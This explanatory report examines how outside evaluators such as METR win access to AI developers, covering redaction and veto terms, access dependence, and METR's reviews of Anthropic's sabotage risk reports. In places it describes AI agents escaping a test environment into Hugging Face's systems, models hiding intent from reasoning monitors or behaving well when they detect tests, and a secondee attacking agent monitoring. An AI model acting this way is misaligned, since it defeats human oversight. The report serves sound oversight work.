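# How outside safety evaluators gain access to AI developers that resist inspection

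## Why evaluators need to be inside, and why developers keep them out

External safety evaluators test an AI model, or the safety practices around it, but do not work for the developer, the organisation that trains the model. The best-known American developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator (some laws say "auditor") may be a nonprofit, a private firm, a university group or a government institute. The work ranges from sending questions to a public chatbot to spending weeks in the developer's offices with a staff laptop. European law requires audits of very large online platforms, but safety evaluators have no general right to enter an AI developer's premises. Most access beyond the public product has therefore required the developer's consent, and the developer has often written the terms.

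### What a released model can and cannot show

Once a developer puts a model on sale, an evaluator can learn a good deal about it without asking anyone. The evaluator sends inputs, reads the outputs and counts how often the model completes a hacking task or gives out instructions it should refuse. Auditors call this black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum any audit needs, because repeated queries are easy, the answers reflect what the system does in practice, and it avoids some of the risks of giving outsiders deeper access.

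Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists the problems this causes. Ordinary test sets miss hidden triggers and rare failures. An evaluator who sees only outputs cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

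The same paper describes two deeper kinds of access. White-box access covers the system itself, including its weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model), and lets the evaluator retrain it to look for dormant dangerous abilities. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference white-box access makes with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An evaluator with black-box access can collect many conversations in which the model treats conservative and liberal users alike, but cannot be sure about conversations nobody tried. White-box access lets the evaluator test whether a classifier can use the model's internal states to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If it cannot, that is much stronger evidence that the model will not treat them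 differently.

Even full access to a released model doesn't let evaluators examine the models a developer has not released. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, raised this problem in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that tests just before release come too late for several dangers. Before release, thieves can steal a model, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) can pursue aims its developer never intended while the developer uses it for internal research.

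In July 2026, agents running in an internal OpenAI test broke out of their isolated environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that one of the models involved was an unreleased research prototype, and that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Evaluators who could only query the public product would not have found the prototype.

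According to METR, a proper investigation of such an incident would need access that only insiders have. Investigators would run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would read complete transcripts of what the agents did, and search the training data to find how often similar episodes had occurred and whether a particular training run had rewarded them. They would also interview staff. Staff opinion is the least objective of these sources but may be among the most useful, since the engineers who run a safeguard are likely to know where it fails, and their doubts may not appear in anything the company publishes.

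### Access in 2024

Evaluators had very little of this two years earlier. At the start of 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. METR said its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which many people took for audits, were instead informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements and "not providing meaningful oversight".

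Government testers fared little better. The British AI Safety Institute had voluntary agreements with five companies to test their models before release. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta nevertheless released new models without giving it access, although by August Google and Anthropic had let it run some tests on Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its American counterpart had not yet evaluated anything. Academic researchers mostly used the same paid access as commercial customers. They risked losing their accounts, because a developer cannot tell a researcher's attempt to break a model's safeguards from anyone else's. The developers themselves decided who could join the special programmes for researchers. At the end of the year, Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*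 reported that the United States still had no binding rule requiring companies to perform safety tests or submit to them. In December 2025 METR still stated on its website that it had no formal arrangement committing any developer to give it access.

### Ways in

In an on-site review, evaluators examine a developer from inside its premises or internal systems, with some freedom to choose what they look at. They have gained this access, or a more limited form of it, through a few channels.

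In a secondment, a person who works for one organisation spends a fixed time working inside another. For example, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, according to the March 2026 entry in METR's list of publications. A personnel exchange moves staff in both directions, by secondment, visit or joint project, as American and Russian nuclear laboratories did in the 1990s. In information sharing, the developer gives an outsider non-public documents, data or model access, and no staff move. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

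Two newer terms describe an outside evaluator's level of access. An embedded evaluator, which OpenAI calls an "embedded assessor", works on the developer's premises or in its systems for weeks or months. An evaluator with employee-level access can use roughly the same internal tools and documents as an employee doing similar work. METR obtained this access at Anthropic in October 2026.

Many of these arrangements get little public attention. They involve a handful of people and a narrow subject, they produce no public verdict on whether a model is safe, and the public hears of them afterwards or not at all. This is a large part of their appeal to a reluctant developer, which can admit one person to look at one system without conceding that anyone else may come. It also makes the arrangements hard for outsiders to judge. During a three-week placement, they can't tell whether it will end in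 a published list of vulnerabilities or a private memo.

### Refusal, delay and restrictive terms

Developers resist inspection in three ways. Refusal is the plainest, and the 2024 releases that bypassed the British institute are examples.

Delay has much the same effect and is harder to object to. Harrington and Vermeulen note that developers explained their hesitation towards the institute partly by asking how it ran its tests, how long these took and how feedback would work. Those are fair questions, but they take time to settle, and a pre-release test no longer serves its purpose once the model is released. Delay can come from disorganization as easily as from reluctance, and an evaluator waiting for a file often cannot tell which.

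The last form is admission on restrictive terms, and by 2026 most of the argument was about this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said the measures discussed included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and only redacted confidential material.

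The dispute concerns two powers that are easy to confuse: a redaction right, which lets the developer remove specified kinds of information from an evaluator's report, and a publication veto, which lets it stop a report or finding altogether. In practice, the line between them depends on how broadly the contract defines "confidential". Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers most of what an evaluator learns inside the company, that clause comes close to a veto. A softer device is the attestation, a formal statement confirming something the evaluator learned informally so that the evaluator can publish it, but it helps only if the developer is willing to sign.

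### The developers' case

The developers' reasons for all this are better than their critics sometimes allow.

The first reason developers keep evaluators out is to protect trade secrets. A valuable training method can be short enough to state in a sentence, so an evaluator can remember it without copying a file. Few people are qualified to evaluate advanced models, and they work with competing developers. METR, for example, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A company that shows evaluators its newest method has to trust them not to let it slip to a competitor, and it would have great difficulty proving a leak.

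Theft of model weights is more serious because it endangers more than the company. Anyone who copies the weights can keep the model permanently and use it without the developer's safeguards, and METR argued in 2025 that merely possessing a powerful model is hazardous for this reason. Each additional account gives attackers another possible way in. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes security risks in remote evaluations of general-purpose AI ("GPAI") models, such as credentials left in an unsecured folder, a contractor with a grudge, a phishing email and a state intelligence service. Evaluators are small organisations, and attackers do target them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for public models, and had later probed its public-facing infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive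 information.

Customer data raises a different problem, since businesses and individuals put their own confidential material into these systems and the developer has duties to them. Legal privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers, but in American courts a company that voluntarily shows such advice to an outsider generally loses the right to withhold it from an opponent. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, privileged material and model architecture stayed off limits even under that unusually open arrangement.

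Outside evaluation also takes staff time. Engineers have to keep an unreleased model running for the evaluators, set their permissions and explain the code, quite possibly in the weeks before a launch, when they have the least time to spare. Retraining a model for a test requires settings that the developer may have spent months finding, so evaluators who want to do it well need either the developer's files or help from its staff. Companies also worry about precedent. Harrington and Vermeulen cite press reports that developers feared giving the British institute access would lead other countries to demand the same.

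Casper and colleagues add that deeper access could expose weak performance, vulnerabilities or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation and possibly create legal liability. Companies are less likely to volunteer this reason. Their other reasons may still be true, but a developer can cite trade secrets when it fears embarrassment, and an outsider will have trouble telling the difference.

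### What evaluators answer

The main reply to the fear of theft is to bring the evaluator to the model. Casper and colleagues propose secure research environments at the developer's own facilities, where evaluators get unrestricted white-box access and the weights never leave the building. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality clauses, written terms of engagement and conflict-of-interest rules. For remote work, they describe evaluators writing tests on a mock model they can fully access, then submitting the tests to run on the real one. They also note that developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers, so employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors.

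Tlaie and Farrell go further and treat on-site work as the most secure format, which makes security a reason to let evaluators in. The technical substitutes are immature. Computing on encrypted data is, by their account, far from ready for modern language models, and nobody knows whether secure hardware enclaves can handle models with billions of parameters. Yet they call on-site evaluation "preferred but currently unfeasible" because there is no international authority for AI and states would see foreign inspectors as spies. These political obstacles are serious for inspection across borders, but much less serious for an American nonprofit visiting an American company. In the meantime, they recommend voluntary on-site evaluations.

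Evaluators can also tighten their own security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes logins that need a physical key or similar device, limits on which programs can run on staff computers, and controls that let researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see.

A locked room protects model weights much better than it protects ideas. Casper and colleagues concede that, without outside legal structures, it is unclear whether a company could hold visitors to its rules as firmly as it holds employees. Safeguards also don't resolve the hardest disagreement, which is over what evaluators may disclose. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a developer considers crucial intellectual property can also be what a reader needs in order to judge the risk. Suppose a new training method taught an agent to hide its mistakes.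 The method would be both the developer's secret and the evaluators' finding, so even after security measures had settled who could see it, the two sides would still have to argue about who could write it down.

Evaluators have their own reason to turn down an offer of access too limited for a thorough audit. Casper and colleagues warn that a shallow audit can be worse than none because it can raise public trust on false grounds.

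### Access dependence

An evaluator invited in by a developer usually hopes to be invited back. This need for the developer's future goodwill, called access dependence, gives the evaluator a reason to soften or withhold findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them.

In an illustration with invented numbers, publishing a finding is worth 10 to the evaluator and keeping future access is worth 50. The evaluator is certain to keep its access if it stays silent, but has a chance *p* of losing it if it publishes. Publishing therefore gains 10 and loses 50 × *p* on average, so the evaluator publishes only when *p* is below 20%. An evaluator who privately puts the risk at 25% will withhold the finding even if the developer never makes a threat.

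Whether evaluators disclose a finding depends a good deal on its size. They would disclose one worth 60 even if doing so ended the relationship with the developer, but one worth 2 only if the risk of ending it was under 4%. If evaluators reason at all like this, the public should expect to hear about disasters but not about smaller problems, such as a safeguard that works somewhat less well than the company claims.

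Under a fixed term, the value of the access an evaluator could lose by publishing falls from 50 as the placement goes on. Halfway through, when the remaining access is worth 25, the evaluator will accept up to a 40% risk of losing it. Once the remaining access is worth less than 10, the evaluator will publish whatever the risk. This works only if the developer has no say over renewal. If it does, the evaluator also risks losing the next term, and a string of short contracts could make it less willing to publish than one long contract would.

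A developer's veto makes trying to publish worth less than 10. If the developer blocks three in four such findings, an attempt is worth 2.5 on average and may still damage the relationship, so the threshold falls to 5%. Banning vetoes returns the threshold to 20% but no higher, because the developer can still decline to invite the evaluators again.

A legal right of entry limits what the developer can take away. If access is worth 50 in total and the law guarantees 40, only the remaining 10 depends on the developer's goodwill. That part might include early notice of a new model, or an engineer who works out what the evaluator really needs to know and answers that. In this example, the evaluator publishes its findings unless it is certain to lose that goodwill.

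Real evaluators do not assign a value to each finding, and most care about their reputation for honesty, which the calculation leaves out. Developers also gain little from a report that nobody believes. But the pressure is real, and some evaluators have acknowledged it. After investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, stood by their findings. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

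### Questions to put to each case

- Who chose the evaluator? A developer that picks its own examiner can avoid a hostile one without ever refusing anybody.
- Who paid? METR takes no money for its evaluations of new models, though companies have given it free computing credits for research.
- How long did the evaluator stay, and who decided on renewal? Short visits miss things. Long ones bring a risk of capture, the drift of an inspector towards the interests or outlook of the organisation it examines, which can happen to people who never think about their next invitation.
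- What did it see, and what stayed off limits?
- Whom could it speak to, and was anyone from the company in the room?
- What could it publish, and could it tell readers that the developer had removed something?
- What changed afterwards? A developer may fix a fault, delay a release or do nothing, and an evaluator with excellent access and no effect has mostly helped the company's reputation.

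## Anthropic and METR: from reading one report to six people inside

METR first tested a Claude model with Anthropic's cooperation in March 2023. A commenter under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that it was hard to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic was overhauling its systems. Both organisations were growing fast and kept changing their points of contact. The commenter proposed that once ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to. By October 2026 Anthropic had given six METR staff office space, company hardware and wide access to its internal systems. Anthropic expanded METR's access in small steps, and METR published the terms of most of them.

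### One report, read from outside

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial version of a safety document that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, might later require. The document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk of sabotage by the models then in use at very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report that October with one review by its own staff and one by METR.

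In reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR worked from information the company shared and placed no staff inside it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the work began on 20 August, when Anthropic sent a small METR team the draft with its planned redactions and opened a shared Slack channel for questions. The team also read the internal reviewers' draft, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4, the main model concerned, fell below one of the company's danger thresholds.

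METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability and that there was no known reason for its written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent. METR could publish the questions but not the answers. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers whom METR could contact in private. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one volunteer. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

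The checklist did expose a mistake. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this text for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave the bad intent out of the text while still acting on it. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem for three of its models.

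Anthropic also asked METR to assess the redactions publicly. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable, since disclosure would plausibly have helped competitors. It still asked for a summary of the redacted comparison between Opus 4 and its predecessor, because a central claim about the model's limited abilities depended on that comparison. Anthropic added a note saying it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but METR could not verify the estimate directly.

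METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement concerned models that might act on bad aims by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems in the report by then. Readers got a better report, but they didn't see the report's earlier draft or most of the criticism that improved it.

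A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic examine the review before publication, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR described an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information, not review the conclusions about safety.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

The next round went faster. Anthropic sent METR a draft sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, METR replied with a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR asked the company more than two dozen questions during the process. This time it published a review of each version, so readers could see the two significant and six minor issues that Anthropic's revisions had removed. METR (2026) recommended starting with the earlier review because it dealt with the report as Anthropic had first supplied it.

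METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the company's conclusion but was more critical of its reasoning. Anthropic had looked for dangerous aims by placing the model in artificial situations. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often the model recognised tests or how this affected its behaviour. METR also listed bad behaviour the company's assessment had missed. It recommended that Anthropic raise the share of internal coding sessions it monitors from 10% to nearly all.

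METR dropped some of its criticisms, or downgraded them to minor, after Anthropic explained things in private correspondence that the public could not inspect. The correspondence also revealed problems that the report had left out. One experiment had methodological faults, and an automated check for harmful incentives in training tasks had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. METR marked the places in its review where private information had changed its view.

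METR thought all five redactions in the draft were defensible, although it said Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic had much more power over METR's own review, whose publication it could veto because the process was still a pilot. It had allowed METR to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if the review never appeared. In the end, METR reworded one minor criticism that revealed too much about changes in training. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

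In May, METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe in this way was very low. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability, so the company relied on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

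METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic could have reported the same result if all sixteen employees had put the chance at 40%. In its title and opening line, Anthropic told staff that the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic also followed up only with the five employees whose first answers had implied more risk.

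One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a no. METR had made the same error in its March review, which stated that all five changed their answers to negative ones after the follow-up. It learned otherwise only when Anthropic shared more about the survey for the May review, and even then it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. The extra documents allowed METR to point to a specific false statement in May, when in March it had only suspected that the survey was weak.

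METR (2026) stated that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without a credible report of it automating a risky field. It also faulted the argument for considering only full automation. AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose the direction, and this might create the same dangers.

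METR expected Anthropic to correct the count. The May reviews were released without redactions, though the contract still allowed a veto. They also came late, when Anthropic already had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which neither the section nor the reviews applied.

### Three weeks inside

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent three weeks on secondment at Anthropic in early 2026, with access to internal systems. The researcher's tests found weaknesses in the monitoring of Anthropic's AI agents, and the company had fixed some of them by the time METR announced the work in March.

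Although the researcher saw more than METR's document reviewers had, the public saw less. METR (2026) stated that the 26-page report went to Anthropic and that only some METR staff received a copy, which was redacted. Everyone else got a summary. It included METR's assurance that no finding severely undermined the main claims of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, but readers had no way to check that assurance. METR later drew on the placement in its public report on four companies' internal models.

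### The September pledge and the October talks

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Anthropic and METR also agreed on an incident investigation in September, but by late November METR's *Updates*, its dated list of publications, included no report from an incident investigation at Anthropic.

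On 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledge, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One possible measure against leaks would have barred an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one person.

Amodei's wording allowed for this, since a promise about "key findings" does not settle who decides which findings are key, or what happens when one contains a trade secret. Anthropic also told Reuters that evaluators decide what to publish, but this applied only to those it had worked with before. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides built a working relationship. If METR was already among the evaluators Anthropic had worked with, Reuters' sources and Anthropic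 may both have been right, but about different negotiations.

Evaluators had meanwhile tried to set minimum standards for outside evaluations. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### What METR asked for and what it got

On 14 October METR published its proposals for developers, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It divides the work into three subjects: what a company's internal incidents reveal about its models' aims, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the development of further AI. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. The table compares METR's main requests with the terms Reuters reported.

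| METR's request | Reported terms at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Access comparable to an employee's | Six people have company hardware, office space and systems access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; three categories stay closed |
| Private interviews with staff | None mentioned |
| Timely publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices; no deadline mentioned |
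| Openness about access limits and redactions | METR may question redactions in public; METR says its report will describe the limits of its access |

The largest change from May is that Anthropic can no longer veto the whole document. It can still require redactions, within narrow definitions, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Readers then learn that the two sides disagree but cannot judge who is right. METR's right to object is still useful because it makes an unreasonable redaction embarrassing for Anthropic.

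Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the model's internal design) remain closed to METR. The lack of access to architecture may limit its work the most. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked whether the model did large amounts of hidden computation between the words it wrote, because the visible reasoning of a model that can do this is a poor guide to its thinking. The answer depends largely on the model's design. If METR's six staff cannot examine that design, they may still have to rely on what Anthropic tells them, as the reviewers did in 2025. How much METR misses because of legal privilege depends on how Anthropic handles incidents. If lawyers run an inquiry, much of the resulting analysis could be off limits.

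Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- At the first, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may dispute in public.
- At the third, where METR sits, the publication rights are similar and the access resembles an employee's.

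SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the first tier. Anthropic said it would consider moving SecureBio up after its current review. The tiers therefore create access dependence, because an evaluator that wants to move up must first write a report that Anthropic accepts. METR has already passed that stage, but Anthropic chose METR and runs the tiers.

### The autumn reviews

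METR published two more reviews that autumn, both of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The first, on 20 October, covered the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The second, on 5 November, covered automated research again. SecureBio reviewed the remaining section, on chemical and biological weapons.

Senior staff at Anthropic disagreed about the misalignment section. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

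Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, and METR's two reviews followed 67 and 83 days later. When a company releases models every few months, a slow review risks describing one that has already been replaced. METR's request for timely publication does not shorten its own analysis. METR lists both documents as external reviews of Anthropic's report. In late November the list still ended with the 5 November review, and no entry was presented as the work of the six people inside Anthropic.

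### What six people can cover

The August report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). Six people can read that comfortably, but reading it won't tell them what Anthropic left out. The worst failure disclosed in August was an omission from the previous report.

For eleven months, until April 2026, the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models ran without the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, because a setting had switched them off. The Next Web reports traffic of about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic's February report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. METR's May review covered only the report's section on automated research, and METR noted that it had not examined the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even a full review of the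 report would probably have missed the problem, because the report did not mention it. An evaluator free to look around the company might at least ask whether the filters run everywhere.

The chance would have been poor, because the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a review queue. When Anthropic finally searched the traffic, it had a Claude model examine every human message. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read 92 of them and found no clearly concerning misuse. If METR's six had read the exchanges at one a minute for eight hours a day, they would have needed about 180 years of working days. Evaluators at this scale depend on AI to do the first reading, and inside Anthropic the obvious tool is another Claude model.

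Anthropic tried this on the August report. It gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. The model finished in 24 minutes, disclosed its conflict of interest, and criticized Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published the report anyway. A METR employee who reached the same view could now object publicly, without that conflict of interest.

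Six people can do a good deal when the question is narrow. One researcher needed three weeks to test part of one monitoring system. Six people could do about a hundred exercises of that size in a year, or fewer after allowing time to write up the results and repeat the tests for each new model. They would also have to cover METR's three subjects, with two people on each. The size of the team is limited by how many outsiders Anthropic will admit and how many qualified people METR can find. METR has money for more staff, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

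### Trust or pressure

One explanation for METR's wider access is that small engagements built trust. METR handled confidential drafts for a year, and three rounds of publication review changed only the wording of one criticism. Anthropic had learned that giving up the veto would do it little harm. Its tiers also start with narrow work and company approval, and give wider rights to evaluators it knows. The order of events fits too, since access began with documents, then expanded to one person for three weeks, and then to six people with desks.

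Trust explains the timing less well, because a working relationship does not usually mature as quickly as the terms changed. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR received more information and one placement, but its right to publish did not improve, and its May reviews still described a general veto. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic was still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, but the veto over METR's findings was gone by 15 October.

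Pressure had built over the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own. Amodei made his pledge publicly in September, and the industry watched to see whether he would keep it. At the end of that month, the leading companies signed a White House accord that listed independent evaluation among four safety measures but did not say how it should work. In an account of the talks published the week of the METR announcement, Reuters described the companies as promoting outside evaluators as a guardrail that would let them develop AI safely without slowing down, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to have a credible evaluator in place.

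But Anthropic did not offer good terms to everyone, as it would have if pressure were the only cause. SecureBio, which had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, still needed approval to publish. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic had named in September as its first embedded evaluator, was still negotiating its terms. Most likely, the summer's events determined when Anthropic gave outsiders more access and how much it gave, while the earlier reviews determined who got that access first. METR's preparation also helped, since it already had the money, the security procedures and a year of practice with Anthropic's documents.

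This is only one relationship, and there is no way to know how it would have developed without the incidents. Two later events would help to separate the explanations. If Anthropic promotes SecureBio after an unwelcome review, that would suggest the ladder works as the company describes it. Pressure would look like the main cause if METR's access shrinks once public attention moves on, and nothing reported so far would prevent Anthropic from reducing that access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

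## Google, Meta and the shared risk report: information without residence

Google and Meta have shown METR confidential material but, as far as is publicly known, have not let its staff work on site. Both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside a developer might act against its wishes. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the result on 19 May. Neither Google nor Meta had much public history with METR, whose list of evaluations done in partnership with a developer includes only OpenAI and Anthropic models.

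### From invitation to publication

METR named the four participants in its executive summary but did not say which companies it had invited. The exercise had no template, so METR and staff at each company worked out the procedure as they went. Until a company approved some of its non-public information for the report, it could make what METR calls a silent exit, leaving without METR mentioning that it had ever taken part.

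Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.

METR combined this with its own testing. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also drew on incidents the companies had privately reported to it and on what they told it about their models' design.

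METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft as a courtesy, then made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

METR examined whatever each company was running internally during the same four weeks, so the timing did not depend on a product launch. By contrast, the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), written for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes developers engaging outside assessors at whatever "times and depths" are most likely to give useful results. In practice, that leaves the developer to choose both. METR designed its exercise to be repeated and tentatively planned another for late 2026, but by late November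 its list of publications included no second joint report.

### What METR controlled

Anthropic and its three competitors had no right to approve the public report. This was new. Eleven days earlier, on 8 May, METR had published its review of Anthropic's section on automated research under a contract that still gave Anthropic a veto. That contract may simply have been out of date, or Anthropic may have found it easier to give up control over a report that was only partly about Anthropic.

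The companies still had a good deal of control over the evidence. They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported the main claims were removed without a note. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. Readers can't check this because they can't see what METR judged unimportant.

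METR acknowledged that its need for access and good relations with the companies influenced the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The high bar is more serious than these omissions because it affected material that METR might otherwise have published, whereas most careful authors would have cut the omitted claims anyway. A reader commenting under the summary concluded that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

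### Findings about four companies at once

METR judged the companies as a group. It concluded that in early 2026 their internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety.

Some of the material identified the company it concerned. In an appendix, METR included findings from its researcher's three-week placement at Anthropic and information Anthropic had supplied for the exercise. Other statements applied to all four companies. For example, METR concluded that each company's most capable model could not, because of its design, carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

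A group verdict does little to show whether Google manages this risk better than Meta. It also does little to reward the most careful company or embarrass the least careful one. The companies received private reports, which may have prompted changes, but the public has no way to tell whether they did.

### Whether company makes it easier to take part

A joint exercise might attract reluctant developers because it singles out no company and makes any company that stays away conspicuous. The 2026 arrangement offers some support for the first reason and much less for the second.

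Suppose METR reports an embarrassing incident at one of four unnamed companies. Readers with no other clues would give each company a one-in-four chance of being responsible. This helps the company where it happened by spreading suspicion to the other three. A developer with a good record would therefore rather be assessed alone, and a group report should appeal most to developers who expect a poor assessment.

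Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a group this small. If three of the four companies let METR name them as having a safeguard, readers will guess that the fourth lacks it. METR could protect the fourth only by not crediting the others by name, which may be one reason it avoided comparisons in general.

Google and Meta joined the shared risk report, and all four companies accepted that they could not veto it. This is consistent with the idea that sharing the exposure made it easier for each company to take part, but it is hardly proof. The companies may have joined for other reasons, and nobody knows whether they would have accepted the same terms alone.

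The option to leave silently weakens the second reason. If METR had invited six companies, and one had declined and another had left after three weeks, the published report would have named the same four. METR made joining easier by letting companies leave without publicity, so the public can infer almost nothing from a company's absence. A second report would change this for the original four. If it didn't include Meta, for example, readers would notice, and Meta would probably have to explain why.

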